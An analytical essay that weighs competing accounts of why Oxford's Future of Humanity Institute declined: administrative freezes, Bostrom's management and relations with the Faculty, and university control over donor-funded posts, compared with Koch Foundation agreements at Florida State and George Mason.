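FHI's staff told Ough that people were dying because of the delay. This is possible but hard to establish, because a forecast saves people only if a government acts on it. The first dashboard had spread widely in some countries but not in the English-speaking ones, so a second one for the West would have needed a new audience. Kulveit concludes, more modestly and more convincingly, that universities process grants on a different timescale from that of a crisis, and that the same problem could arise with other risks FHI studied.

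### Why delay seemed so costly

Ough uses Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) to explain why people at FHI felt more strongly about paperwork than most academics, who complain about it and then fill it in. *Astronomical Waste* argues that the future could contain so many happy lives that any delay in reaching it is an enormous loss. Bostrom cites an estimate of about 10^46 potential lives lost for each century that humanity delays settling its own cluster of galaxies.

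In the same paper, however, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, since a delay loses only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. On this view, a slow appointment at FHI was a disaster only if it made extinction more likely, though even a tiny effect would be enough. Suppose that ten trillion people could live in the future and that one year of a researcher's work reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The expected value of that year is 10^13 × 10^-9 = 10,000 lives, so a six-month delay that nobody makes up loses 5,000 expected lives.

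Both inputs are invented, which is a problem for the argument as well as the example. An administrator cannot check the one-in-a-billion figure. With stakes this large, almost any procedure looks unjustified, including those that prevent fraud. But FHI's staff had a reason to hurry that did not depend on trillions of future people. Many of them expected advanced AI within decades, and safety research is of little use if it arrives after the systems do.

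### The strain on operations staff

FHI tried to keep administration away from its researchers, so the work fell on a few operations staff, who handled hiring, money and events. In Sandberg's report, Bostrom describes Tanya Singh working 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, another manager, clearing a backlog of messages at weekends. Flynn insists that Singh's hours are not exaggerated. Ough says only that Singh "sometimes" worked such days, which is more plausible because keeping those hours for weeks would have left her about two hours a night to sleep.

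Flynn admires these colleagues but regrets that their sacrifices harmed their health, their families and in some cases their careers, and asks others not to copy them. A smaller grievance dates from October 2021, when regulations barred FHI's staff from the institute's own nap room in Trajan House.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI in an earlier period, replied to Flynn in the same discussion. He agreed about the overwork but said that the load was "not just about the faculty". In his view, FHI had praised people for working absurd hours when it should have fixed a "clearly dysfunctional situation", which it could have done in the early years.

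Hiring more administrators, the obvious solution, had become harder by 2020 because the University of Oxford's emergency protocol required central approval for new administrative posts, even externally funded ones. Open Philanthropy at some point recommended $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operating costs, but through an outside charity.

### Slow rules and a sudden stop

Everyone quoted so far worked at FHI. No administrator from the Faculty has given their side of the 308 emails or explained what happened with the lost candidate. There are also good reasons for some of the rules. If a grant falls short, the university has to pay the salary, and checking whether the grant is sufficient takes time even when it is.

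A bigger problem for this view is that Oxford was slow throughout FHI's life, yet FHI grew from four people to about 40 under broadly the same system. Slow administration can explain why it didn't reach 60, or why the large 2018 award went partly unspent, but not why an institute that had been hiring for fifteen years suddenly had to stop.

*Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg's personal essay on the closure, offers a partial answer. Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef, full of nooks in which odd fish can live, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". While the institute was small, it could get by on informal arrangements and friendly exceptions, but as it grew it needed the university's system itself to work. This account is milder than Flynn's and presents the trouble as a consequence of success. It describes growing friction but doesn't explain the decision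 to impose a freeze.

Oxford restricted recruitment across the university in 2020. The vice-chancellor announced the restrictions in a staff email, and BBC News reported in *Coronavirus* that they would last for an initial twelve months. The terms varied by type of post.

| Type of post | Rule from 21 April 2020 |
|---|---|
| Research post paid wholly from external grants, except at the most senior grade | Exempt |
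| Research post paid partly by the university | Division and central panel must approve a new post |
| New administrative post, whatever the source of money | Division and central panel must approve |
| Longer fixed-term contract for an administrator | Central panel must approve |
| Outside contractor | A panel considers the appointment |

Cherwell reported at the time that externally funded research posts were exempt from the general hiring freeze. If Oxford counted Open Philanthropy's money as an external grant, the exemption covered most of FHI's research posts, and the general freeze did not require FHI to stop hiring for them. But it may well have hurt FHI's overworked administration.

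In November 2020 the university passed control of the protocol to its divisions. According to the University of Oxford's *Recruitment Protocol in MPLS*, the science division's version exempted most posts with at least 80% external funding. Philosophy's division, Humanities, may have chosen stricter terms. By Ough's dating, FHI's hiring stopped at about the time of the handover. The timing may be a coincidence, but the handover gave people closer to the Faculty more control over recruitment. Even a strict rule for the whole division would not explain why GPI kept hiring.

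### The claim of deliberate obstruction

Former staff answer the objection that slowness can't explain a freeze by saying that they don't think slowness caused it. All of those Ough interviewed for the magazine article believed that the freeze and several other measures were meant to stifle FHI's work. Bostrom told Ough that the rules piling up by 2019 or 2020 were all "instituted to throw sand into the gears".

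The best evidence for this view is the freeze on fundraising. An overstretched office might lose forms or answer emails late, but somebody must have decided to forbid FHI to raise money, and not to do the same to GPI. Several staff also say that relations got worse after the new chair arrived in 2018, which is weaker evidence. The Faculty's choice of a part-time administrator to replace Singh is weaker evidence too, since it could equally reflect a shortage of staff or a judgement that a shrunken institute needed less help.

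The witnesses are mostly guessing about the university's motives. One FHI alumnus wondered whether jealousy of the institute's status played a part. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university's coolness towards effective altruism had to come from a personal grudge. Neither cites a document or an incident as evidence, and the second was not at FHI.

The Faculty or the university therefore very likely restricted FHI on purpose, but it is much less certain that anyone meant to destroy it. A faculty might stop an institute from growing because it could not administer the people already there, or because it wanted the institute to behave differently. The occasional thaws and Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant through the university fit these aims better than a plan to destroy FHI. Former staff could answer that the Faculty could easily make a few concessions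 while the institute went on losing people. Closing FHI outright in 2020, two years after its record donation, would have been much harder to defend than letting its contracts run out.

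## The view that the institute mishandled its host

Several former staff put much of the blame on FHI's own management. The main source is Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to run the institute and dealt with the Faculty from 2011 to 2015. In the online discussion of Sandberg's report, someone asked whether Oxford had been jealous, worried about its reputation or simply incompetent. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the largest single cause of the outcome was probably Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship with the Faculty.

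Ó hÉigeartaigh had copied the phrase from the question and later said he would have put it differently in another context, but he stood by the claim. It is partly a guess, since he left about five years before the freeze. He also thinks Oxford's administration was poor and at times behaved very badly, though not much worse than one should expect of a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to work there and benefited from its reputation. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore thinks Bostrom should have learned to operate within its constraints or taken FHI elsewhere.

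### The head of administration

When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011, people at FHI regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know him and began meeting him monthly to discuss FHI's plans. Nearly all the plans turned out to be possible. Sometimes FHI had to follow a process it had been ignoring, or tell somebody who needed to know. Its failure to do so had been causing the administrator a lot of extra work. After that, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

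Ó hÉigeartaigh's story reflects well on him, and the administrator has not given his own version. But it is more specific than most of what former staff say about the Faculty's motives. Ó hÉigeartaigh says most of the obstruction stopped after FHI changed how it dealt with one official, though the rules stayed the same. He believes he also partly repaired relations with the Oxford Martin School, at least for a while.

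Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks FHI was right to fight for its independence in research. He credits Bostrom's stubbornness with protecting it, and says nobody else could have created the institute. But he remembers Bostrom being just as stubborn about things that had no bearing on research, "from expensive cups to fonts", and treating them as battles to win against the university. (Sandberg gives a harmless example of this pedantry, a running argument he and Bostrom had about exactly how concave the edges of FHI's diamond logo should be.) The battles with the university took time on both sides and used up goodwill that FHI later needed.

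### Gmail and risk assessments

According to Ough, the university reproved FHI's staff for offences such as using Gmail instead of Outlook, the university's email system, and travelling without risk assessments. Ough calls these misdeeds minor but says they irritated the university, and that FHI seems to have had a reputation for being difficult to deal with.

Both rules had sensible reasons. British universities must answer requests under freedom-of-information and data-protection law, which is harder when staff keep work correspondence in outside accounts. They also have a duty of care towards employees who travel for work. Neither rule limited what FHI could study, and its researchers should have understood the purpose of a risk assessment.

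A former colleague told Ough that Bostrom is "an extreme stickler for rules". The remark comes up in connection with the ban on contacting his staff during his 2023 suspension. A director can strictly obey a direct order and still neglect routine paperwork, so the remark does little to weaken the other evidence.

### Who paid for the fights

Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint about FHI's praise for overwork is part of the same argument. When an institute picks an unnecessary fight with its host, its operations staff do the extra work. If they do it at night and at weekends, and their colleagues admire them for it, the director has little reason to notice how much of their time the fight takes. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that FHI's lack of cooperation often took up far more of its own team's time than cooperating would have. FHI may therefore have caused some of the work that Flynn and others blame on Oxford,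 perhaps including a few of the 308 emails, though nobody has shown this for a particular case.

In a tribute that Sandberg prints, Bostrom calls the efforts of FHI's administrators heroic and contrasts "the caliber of our people" with that of typical university administrators. Some generosity was natural towards colleagues who had given a great deal. But FHI depended on the Faculty's administrators for every appointment and payment. If they had any idea that its director thought this way, they can't have been keen to do it favours.

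### A director who was hard to reach

Ough writes that, by all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty. He spent six months of each year with his family in Montreal. For the rest of the year he arrived at the office in the afternoon and worked into the small hours. Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. This routine suited a philosopher writing long books, but it left few hours for university officials or junior researchers to meet him.

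The critics don't quite agree on what was wrong inside FHI. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that Bostrom's "autocratic leadership" overrode the signs of trouble. She considers stubbornness a good quality in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that has to navigate a "deeply political" landscape. The former employee who described the freeze online had almost the opposite complaint and resigned partly because there was too little management. Both complaints could be true if Bostrom kept important decisions for himself but was seldom around to make or explain them.

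Another former researcher wrote in early 2023 that they knew nobody who thought Bostrom added value as a manager. They softened this claim after reading Ó hÉigeartaigh's comments on FHI's earlier years. The researcher also pointed out that the news on FHI's website was six years old. FHI lost the ability to update the site in 2022, but the news was already years old by then.

On the other hand, a research scholar at FHI from 2018 to 2020 never heard anyone say in those years that Bostrom should step down, although FHI's operational problems were obvious to everyone. Much of the discontent with his leadership may therefore date from after the freeze, when FHI could not replace the colleagues who were leaving and working there would have been frustrating under any director.

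### The resignation letter

Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, set out the criticism most carefully in his resignation letter of August 2021. He addressed the letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. It isn't public, but Cotton-Barratt showed it to Ough, who found its criticism serious but gently worded.

The letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. It said that he delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed FHI by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. The former employee, who almost certainly means the same letter, adds that it blamed FHI's inability to hire or raise funds on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty". That phrase alone doesn't show which side was unreasonable.

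The letter eventually reached the Faculty, to the dismay of FHI's staff. Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Ough doesn't say who did. Bostrom considered the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm". He attributed it to effective altruism's culture of extreme openness and said that it "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had written the letter in the hope of helping FHI improve, and that Bostrom had done a great job of building it.

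Bostrom's estimate of a lost year is hard to check because it implies that talks with the Faculty were making progress in the summer of 2021, and no other source describes such progress. The leaked letter could well have harmed FHI, mainly because its criticism was believable. The Faculty now had a senior insider's word that the director had neglected the Faculty. But FHI had already been unable to hire normally for at least seven months, and the restrictions outlasted the lost year, so the letter can't explain much of what happened.

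### Sandberg's three paragraphs

Sandberg is loyal to FHI and blames the Faculty's bureaucracy for its decline, but he also admits to failures by the institute. Haggstrom (2024), a mathematician who calls the Faculty's treatment of FHI harsh, points out that Sandberg gives these failures only three short paragraphs. The final report runs to about 90 pages, many of them taken up by photographs.

Sandberg writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He adds that FHI several times made "serious missteps" in messages to other parts of the university, because it misjudged how people there would take them. He gives no examples, but FHI's request that Open Philanthropy lobby the vice-chancellor for more autonomy would be a plausible one, since it bypassed the Faculty. He recommends finding friendly "translators" who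 know both sides, which fairly describes Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier role.

The last of the three paragraphs is about growth. An organisation of four people can coordinate by talking, but one of forty needs deputies, routines and clear responsibilities. Sandberg thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to replace its informal structure gracefully. By then researchers could set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy, so a Faculty official with a question might not have known whom to ask.

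Directly after these paragraphs, Sandberg lists what made FHI work, including very few planning meetings and little emphasis on structure, process, or "organizational politics". He sees the tension and warns imitators not to ignore institutional politics. But the passage suggests that FHI neglected its host largely by choice, and that many of its members liked the result.

The list of strengths also includes short contracts, which let FHI take chances on untested people. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that such contracts put off mid-career academics, who rarely give up a permanent post for a temporary one, especially if they have families. They are also the most likely to know how a faculty works and whom to talk to, so the contracts probably left FHI short of people who could translate between it and the faculty.

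### What Bostrom's defenders say

The main reply is that FHI's refusal to fit in made it successful. Universities constantly press researchers to please committees and choose safe topics, a pressure that Ó hÉigeartaigh himself says is hard to overstate. One defender argued in the online discussion that FHI had kept its integrity longer than any similar institute, while others had given in and become hollow. On this view, a long conflict always produces visible mistakes, and it makes no sense to call the person who held out for nineteen years incompetent.

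Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that this treats intellectual independence, administrative procedure and relations with officials as one thing, when they overlapped only a little. He advised anyone who wants to be "weird" in one respect to be easy to deal with in others. His own time at FHI supports this, since monthly meetings with the head of administration didn't stop Bostrom from writing *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. After talking privately to other people from FHI, the defender conceded that a lack of empathy and practicality towards the university had hurt both sides.

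It may still be hard to find a director who fights only the battles that matter. Ó hÉigeartaigh traces both FHI's independence and its administrative trouble to Bostrom's stubbornness, and wishes only that Bostrom had used it more selectively. He says that he regularly talked Bostrom out of ideas that would have annoyed the university for no good reason, but that this was stressful and required him to be stubborn too. The practical answer would have been to give someone else the authority to overrule Bostrom on administration.

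Another participant in the discussion asked why FHI had to manage the relationship at all, given that it brought Oxford money and prestige. Cotton-Barratt replied that FHI had borrowed prestige from Oxford and would return it later "with interest". If he is right, the Faculty had most of the administrative work while FHI was borrowing that prestige, but much of the benefit would come later and go to the university as a whole.

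### Whether the offences justified a freeze

Gmail accounts and missing forms don't justify stopping an institute from hiring. A university has milder remedies, such as refusing to pay for a trip until the traveller has filled in the form. Chappell, who works at another university, called the ban on fundraising "extremely unusual" and hoped to learn the reasons for such hostility.

The freeze makes more sense as a response to workload. If each FHI employee caused the Faculty more work than an ordinary researcher would, every new appointment added to the load, and the 2018 award was meant to pay for many appointments. The Faculty was already struggling to spend that money, so it also had little reason to let FHI raise more. An anonymous critic claimed online in early 2023 that the Faculty meant the freeze to last until FHI had sorted out its administrative problems. No document has confirmed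 this, and the critic was calling for Bostrom to step down at the time, but the claim would explain why the freeze was occasionally relaxed.

If that was the aim, the method was poor, because FHI needed good administrators to improve its administration and could not freely recruit them. The Faculty's replacement for Singh was only part-time. The Faculty was entitled to insist on better management, but by then it was also making that harder to achieve.

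These witnesses can say little about what the Faculty wanted, because all of them worked for FHI and most had little contact with its host.

| Witness | Time at FHI | View of the Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Ó hÉigeartaigh | 2011–2015 | Regular dealings as a manager; worked with Oxford on possible solutions in 2022 |
| Cotton-Barratt | Until August 2021 | Ran a programme that the freeze stopped from recruiting |
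| Sandberg | 2006–2024 | Long experience, mainly as a researcher |
| Cremer | Some time after the scholars' programme opened in 2018 | No known dealings |
| Former employee | From October 2021 | Conversations with colleagues and a few emails |

Only Ó hÉigeartaigh dealt regularly with the Faculty's administrators, but that was under different people and before the large grants. Flynn, who did similar work when FHI was bigger, concluded that Oxford killed it. Both accounts may be accurate for their own periods. FHI could have used up the Faculty's patience in the early years, leaving later staff like Flynn to deal with officials who no longer gave it the benefit of the doubt.

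### Whether diplomacy could have worked after 2020

Ó hÉigeartaigh says that FHI could certainly have fixed its problems in his time, but he doubts that his remedy would have worked later, because of the resentment on both sides. He compares the later relationship to a failing marriage, in which each side interprets whatever the other does in the worst possible way. Even a sensible proposal from FHI could then have looked like another attempt to get around the rules.

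Better diplomacy alone would therefore probably not have saved FHI after 2020. A change of leadership might have worked better, because it would have given the Faculty someone new to deal with and a reason to relax the freeze without admitting a mistake. The Faculty let the Global Priorities Institute go on hiring, which suggests that it did not object in principle to donor-funded work on the long-term future. But nobody outside the Faculty knows whether it would have accepted a new director or had already decided to get rid of FHI.

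The best time to act was between 2015, when Ó hÉigeartaigh left, and 2018, when the large award arrived and the Faculty got its new chair. In those years FHI had about £1 million a year, a growing reputation and no freeze, and it could have appointed a senior deputy with real power over administration and regular access to the Faculty. Ó hÉigeartaigh publicly suggested a co-director in early 2023, but by then the university was investigating Bostrom and only a handful of staff remained.

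## The view that universities must control what donors pay for

The principled case for Oxford starts from the university's responsibility for everyone it employs and everything they do in its name, whoever pays their salaries. Academics who know a subject should judge whether a candidate deserves a post in it and whether the research is sound. A donor who can bypass those academics can buy the standing of an Oxford post, which other people have to earn. The university must therefore keep control over appointments and research even when a donor covers the whole cost.

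Nobody from the Faculty of Philosophy has made this case in public. It comes from general arguments about universities and donors, and the Faculty may have had different reasons for restricting FHI.

In *Open records request reveals donor influence at George Mason University*, the American free-speech group FIRE traces the principle to a 1957 Supreme Court case. Justice Felix Frankfurter listed four freedoms that a university needs, beginning with the freedom to decide "on academic grounds who may teach". The case concerned a state government that had questioned a lecturer about his politics, so FIRE stretches the principle by applying it to donors. This seems fair, since donors who choose professors are not obviously less of a danger than government officials who do.

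The best evidence that donors try to pick professors comes from the foundation of Charles Koch, an American industrialist who promotes free-market economics. The foundation paid for posts at two public universities, Florida State and George Mason, and campaigners obtained many of the funding agreements through public-records requests.

### Florida State University

In a 2008 agreement, the foundation pledged $1.5 million for posts in Florida State's economics department, the St. Petersburg Times reported in 2011. *A Student Review of FSU Gift Acceptance Policy* (2015), by the campaign groups FSU Progress Coalition and UnKoch My Campus, quotes the agreement's central clause, under which no money would reach a post "without the review and approval" of an advisory board. The board had three members and decided by unanimous vote. According to the campaigners, the foundation appointed all three.

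The same report quotes a 2007 memo in which the department's chair, Bruce Benson, explained the offer to colleagues. The donors wanted students to learn about the benefits of markets and the failures of government, and the department to hire people who would teach this. Otherwise, Benson wrote, "they are not willing to fund us". The foundation would not commit the full sum unless Benson stayed on as chair. Benson later confirmed that the documents were authentic but said they reflected the "early stages of discussion", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Koch Foundation proposal to college*.

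Accounts differ on how the foundation used its power. The St. Petersburg Times reported that the foundation rejected nearly 60% of the faculty's suggestions in 2009. The university's president, Eric Barron, told WFSU (2011), a local public broadcaster, that the two professors who got the jobs were not even on the list of the foundation's representative. In *An open letter to our current and future university partners* (2018), the Charles Koch Foundation says that it never exercised its option to review candidates. The first and last claims can hardly both be true. Perhaps the foundation's people screened a long list and then agreed to pay for two candidates they had not favoured, which the foundation might not call a review.

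Two people with long ties to the university, but none to its economics department, read the agreement in 2011 and drew attention to it, as they recall in *Fine Print*, an article for the American Association of University Professors. Barron asked a faculty committee to investigate. After the committee reported, he said that the faculty had picked the people they wanted to work with, though the agreement "leaves open the possibility" of more influence than anyone intended, according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *FSU faculty approves Koch deal, caveats*.

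An earlier draft by Jayne Standley, who co-chaired the committee, was much harsher. The campaigners obtained it and reprinted it in full. Standley wrote that the foundation had a veto over candidates, approved the job advertisement in advance and held its own interviews at the conference where the department was interviewing. She recommended that the university consider ending the agreement, whereas the final report proposed only suspending parts of it until the two sides revised them. But she also recorded that the economists unanimously thought their two new colleagues were outstanding and did not fear bias in their work.

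The draft also shows that people inside the university helped the donor. Economists had asked for a vote on the agreement, but their dean refused because, as he told the committee, he did not intend to take their advice. A doctoral student of Benson's worked for the foundation and wrote the first proposal. The donor was able to bypass the academics largely because senior people at the university allowed it.

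The two sides amended the agreement in 2013. Under the text reprinted in Academe Blog's *An MOU Relating to a Grant from the Koch Foundation* (2015), the economists nominate a candidate, the dean approves the choice and the department makes an offer. Only then does the foundation learn who the candidate is and decide whether to pay. If it declines, the offer stands and the university has to find the salary. Two of the three board members must now come from the department. (The campaigners say that the foundation still chooses them. The sentence in the agreement is so loosely written that it could mean this or could give the foundation only its own representative.)

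Florida State University argues in a statement that this order protects the faculty, because the department must be willing to support the post whether or not the money comes. The leaders of its faculty senate agreed. The order does make it harder for a donor to choose a professor, but a department that hopes for more grants knows what sort of candidate the foundation likes. The foundation also kept the right to withdraw future money in order to protect the programme's objectives.

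The university also relaxed its general rules. Its 2005 policy said that donors "may not" sit on committees that selected people who would benefit from their gifts, unless the president authorised it. The 2013 policy only stated a preference against donors sitting on such committees and capped a donor's share of the votes at 49%. On a board that decides unanimously, that cap doesn't stop a donor from blocking decisions, because one vote is enough.

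### George Mason University

George Mason University, in Virginia, depended more on donors than Oxford did. In AAUP's *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*, a professor there describes it as a fairly new university with a very small endowment. Its arrangements with the Koch family also go back further than Oxford's with its donors. The George Mason University Foundation's 1990 *Memorandum of Understanding* set up a chair in international economics with $250,000 from each of two Koch foundations and gave the donors a seat on the nominating committee.

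The agreements that caused the later scandal date from 2003 to 2011. *Tyler Cowen, Koch Brothers Funding, Mercatus Center, George Mason University* (Scofield, 2018) reproduces the clauses of one from 2007. Under that agreement, a committee of five chose the first candidates. Two donors named one member each, and one of those two had to teach at the university. The other three members were the department's chair, a colleague, and the head of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre based at the university. The donors' two nominees needed only the Mercatus head's vote for a majority.

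An advisory board then assessed the professor's work periodically and could recommend removing the professor from the chair. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university*, an Associated Press story, describes this as a say in hiring and firing. Speaking for the foundation, Hardin (2018) calls such reports inaccurate in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants*. The text of the agreement supports a view between these two, since the board could only recommend removal and nearly all the agreements left the final decision on appointments to the university. Even so, a professor who knows that a donor's allies will assess their work each year has a reason to please them.

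The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, wrote in 2014 that "Academic freedom is never for sale. Period." He told the faculty in April 2018, after the agreements became public, that they fell short of the standards of independence he expected. He cancelled the one that was still running and moved its last $67,935 to general funds, according to FIRE, which receives money from the Koch foundation. The foundation defended the agreements by saying that many universities offered donors this kind of role at the time and that some still did.

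A review by the university supports the foundation on this point. According to Higher Ed Dive, a panel found troubling language in 29 of 300 active agreements that paid for faculty posts. *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018), by the campaign group UnKoch My Campus, describes several clauses from other donors. One gave the donors a place on the search committee for a post on Islam and globalisation. Another let a foundation end its grant if a named director left, and made later payments depend on its approval of the successor.

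In 2019 George Mason adopted new rules, which CBS News' *George Mason Tightens Donor Rules After Uproar Over Koch* calls a response to the outcry. A professor there explains in Academe Blog's *A Hard-Fought Win for Transparency at GMU* (2019) that future gift agreements became subject to public-records law and that a committee with more faculty members now publishes the terms of gifts. The university's current *Gift Acceptance Policy*, from January 2025, forbids any gift that influences faculty selection or gives a donor influence over whether particular people keep their jobs. It doesn't cover research grants, which have separate rules, and the president can approve exceptions.

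The newer Koch agreements are also different, because the foundation has given up its say over who is hired but kept control of the money. In the Charles Koch Foundation's *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (2018), the foundation offers up to $5 million over seven years for three posts and leaves selection to the university's "sole discretion". But the university must apply for each year's payment and return any money not spent on the posts. The foundation may refuse a payment after the university has hired people whom it may have to employ for decades.

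### How far the comparison fits FHI

Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to FHI looks more like the newer Koch agreements than the older ones.

| Agreement | Who chose the staff | What the donor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Florida State, 2008 | The department, subject to the donor's board | Block the money for any post |
| Florida State, 2013 | The department and dean, before the donor saw a name | Decline to pay for the person chosen |
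| George Mason, 2007 | A committee with two donor nominees out of five, then the university | Help to pick candidates; an advisory board could recommend removal |
| George Mason, 2018 | The university | Refuse a yearly payment |
| FHI, 2018 | FHI, through Oxford's procedures | Withhold the part of the award that depended on hiring |

Nobody has accused Open Philanthropy of choosing FHI's researchers or telling them what to conclude. It did decide which subjects would grow, since most of the money was for biosecurity, AI governance and a training programme, but universities routinely accept this from donors. FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, says that whole fields start from shared assumptions, and he draws the line at donors turning these into "mandatory ideological requirements". An institute that studies threats to humanity will mostly attract people who think the threats are serious, but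 there is no evidence that FHI or its donor made this shared assumption a condition of employment.

The principle therefore gives Oxford good grounds for controlling individual appointments at FHI, but weaker grounds for stopping them all. If the Faculty doubted FHI's judgement of candidates, it could have put more of its own philosophers on the selection panels, as in the institute's early years. It could also have rejected the weaker candidates and let FHI hire the rest. A complete stop makes sense on academic grounds only if the Faculty had lost confidence in the whole institute, in which case one would expect it to have explained the problem to FHI's staff.

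Oxford hasn't applied the principle strictly elsewhere. It gives Leonard Blavatnik's foundation a veto, within reason, over the appointment of the dean of the school named after him. That is a more direct say in an appointment than Open Philanthropy is known to have had at FHI. The two cases involve different parts of the university, and a philosopher might well disapprove of both, but Oxford as a whole can hardly claim that it never gives donors influence over appointments.

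FHI could also argue that university control restricts academic freedom. When outsiders pressed Florida State to drop the Koch money, the economics department's new chair, Mark Isaac, replied that stopping his colleagues from applying to a foundation because people disliked it would be a "gross violation of academic freedom". FHI's researchers were academics too, and the freeze on fundraising stopped them from seeking grants for work they had chosen themselves.

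This reply is only partly convincing. A university's right to govern itself often conflicts with a researcher's right to choose a subject, and researchers have no right to unlimited space and administrative help. But at Florida State outsiders objected to money the department wanted, whereas at Oxford the host itself objected and singled out one institute. The Faculty could still have been right, but it should have given its own researchers a reason.

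### The appeal to the vice-chancellor

The closest thing to donor pressure in FHI's history started with a request from FHI itself. According to Ough, the institute asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to suggest to Oxford's vice-chancellor that FHI should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this "did not go down well with Oxford". He doesn't date the request or report what the foundation said, and the university hasn't given its own account.

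The request is easy to understand from FHI's side. Its staff thought the Faculty was stifling the institute, the donor's money was going unspent, and the donor was FHI's only ally sure of a meeting with the vice-chancellor. Donors often speak to vice-chancellors, and a foundation that has promised £13.3 million may reasonably ask why the money can't be used. Open Philanthropy was not asking for a job for anyone, and more autonomy for FHI would have given academics more freedom.

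Philosophers in the Faculty would have seen it differently. FHI was an academic unit under their supervision, and it had asked its funder to ask the head of the university to reduce that supervision. If this had worked, the amount of money behind FHI would have decided who governed it. Economists at Florida State had a similar experience when their dean sided with the donor and refused them a vote. The purpose in Oxford was more respectable, but a faculty that gives way once can expect other well-funded groups to try the same.

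The appeal was therefore a mistake even if FHI deserved more autonomy. It gave the Faculty a principled reason to resist when FHI's strongest complaint was about paperwork. But the appeal probably didn't cause the freeze, because an institute has little reason to ask for outside help until it is already in trouble. It more likely came after the first restrictions.

### Whether the research was good enough

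If academics are to judge research, their opinion of FHI's work matters. An academic from another Oxford department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". This second-hand impression from one unnamed person is the only direct evidence of what the Faculty thought of FHI's research.

Cremer, the former research scholar who criticised Bostrom's leadership, told Ough that much of FHI's work was poor and may even have hindered efforts to understand and deal with global risk. Her main objection is to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate threats. She thinks researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce many dangers at once. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes new animal diseases more likely. Existential risk researchers tend to look for better protective equipment rather than address the farming. According to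 Ough, FHI's usual reply is that looking for deeper causes is worthwhile but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institution.

This disagreement about method doesn't show that FHI's papers were bad. Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on global catastrophic risk, has his own doubts about the method. He thinks Bostrom's picture of a single AI system escaping and taking over the world is outdated, because AI now seems to be developing as many systems. But he thinks it would be harsh to call it a mistake, given how early Bostrom proposed it. He also credits FHI with backing up its fame "with significant research", and compares it favourably with well-known authors who write about the fate of civilisation without studying it for long.

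Another charge is that FHI drifted from research into campaigning. In an online discussion of the closure, one participant sympathised with Oxford for this reason, citing a paper that proposed a new national institute for biological security. Another participant found the example unconvincing because social scientists routinely recommend policies, many of them more controversial. The second participant was surely right, since Oxford has a school of government and proposing a public institute during a pandemic is well within what universities do. The charge would be more serious if FHI had fixed its conclusions in advance to suit a funder, but nobody has produced an example of this.

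Poor quality is also a weak explanation for the freeze, because the Faculty had plenty of time to consider the 2018 award and accepted it when much of FHI's best-known work had already been published. Either the philosophers' opinion of FHI fell between 2018 and 2020, or they had never thought much of it and tolerated it while it was small.

### Too few funders

A donor can influence research more subtly than by giving instructions. If one foundation pays for most of a field, researchers can guess what it likes and write accordingly, and no clause in any agreement will show it. Benson's memo openly describes this process at Florida State.

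Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made a related argument in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They wrote that one school of thought, which hopes for a vast technological future, had come to dominate the study of existential risk, and that the field relied too heavily on a few rich funders with similar views. In an online post about the paper, they wrote that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it, for fear of offending those funders. Other people had told them that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism.

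Cremer and Kemp didn't name the colleagues, so their story is hard to check, but it is believable because researchers on short contracts have good reason to worry about their next grant. On the other hand, the paper was published, and FHI had given one of its authors a place on a programme that Open Philanthropy paid for. In its early years, the field depended on a few funders because hardly anyone else wanted to pay for it, but that didn't make the dependence any less risky.

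FHI's finances moved in the direction that worried Cremer and Kemp. In 2017 most of its income came from academic grants that expert reviewers had assessed. A year later, one foundation had promised it several times its annual budget. A host university might reasonably fear that such an institute would answer to its funder first, and that the university would have to redeploy dozens of staff if the funder lost interest.

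But a faculty worried about FHI's dependence on one funder should have encouraged it to find others. The freeze on fundraising instead left FHI relying on the donor it already had, and in 2021 Oxford accepted another grant from that donor. This worry may have contributed to the Faculty's general unease, but it makes little sense as the reason for the freeze.

### Whether Oxford was protecting its reputation

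A simpler version of the university's case is that FHI had become an embarrassment. Most newspaper readers probably assumed this in April 2024, since reports of the closure dwelt on Bostrom's email and the scandals around effective altruism.

It cannot explain the freeze, which began about two years before FTX collapsed and the email became public. FHI's public reputation was, if anything, at its height in 2020. In March of that year Ord had published *The Precipice*, a book on the dangers facing humanity, and FHI's biosecurity team had drawn attention to the outbreak in Wuhan before most of the world went into lockdown. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations.

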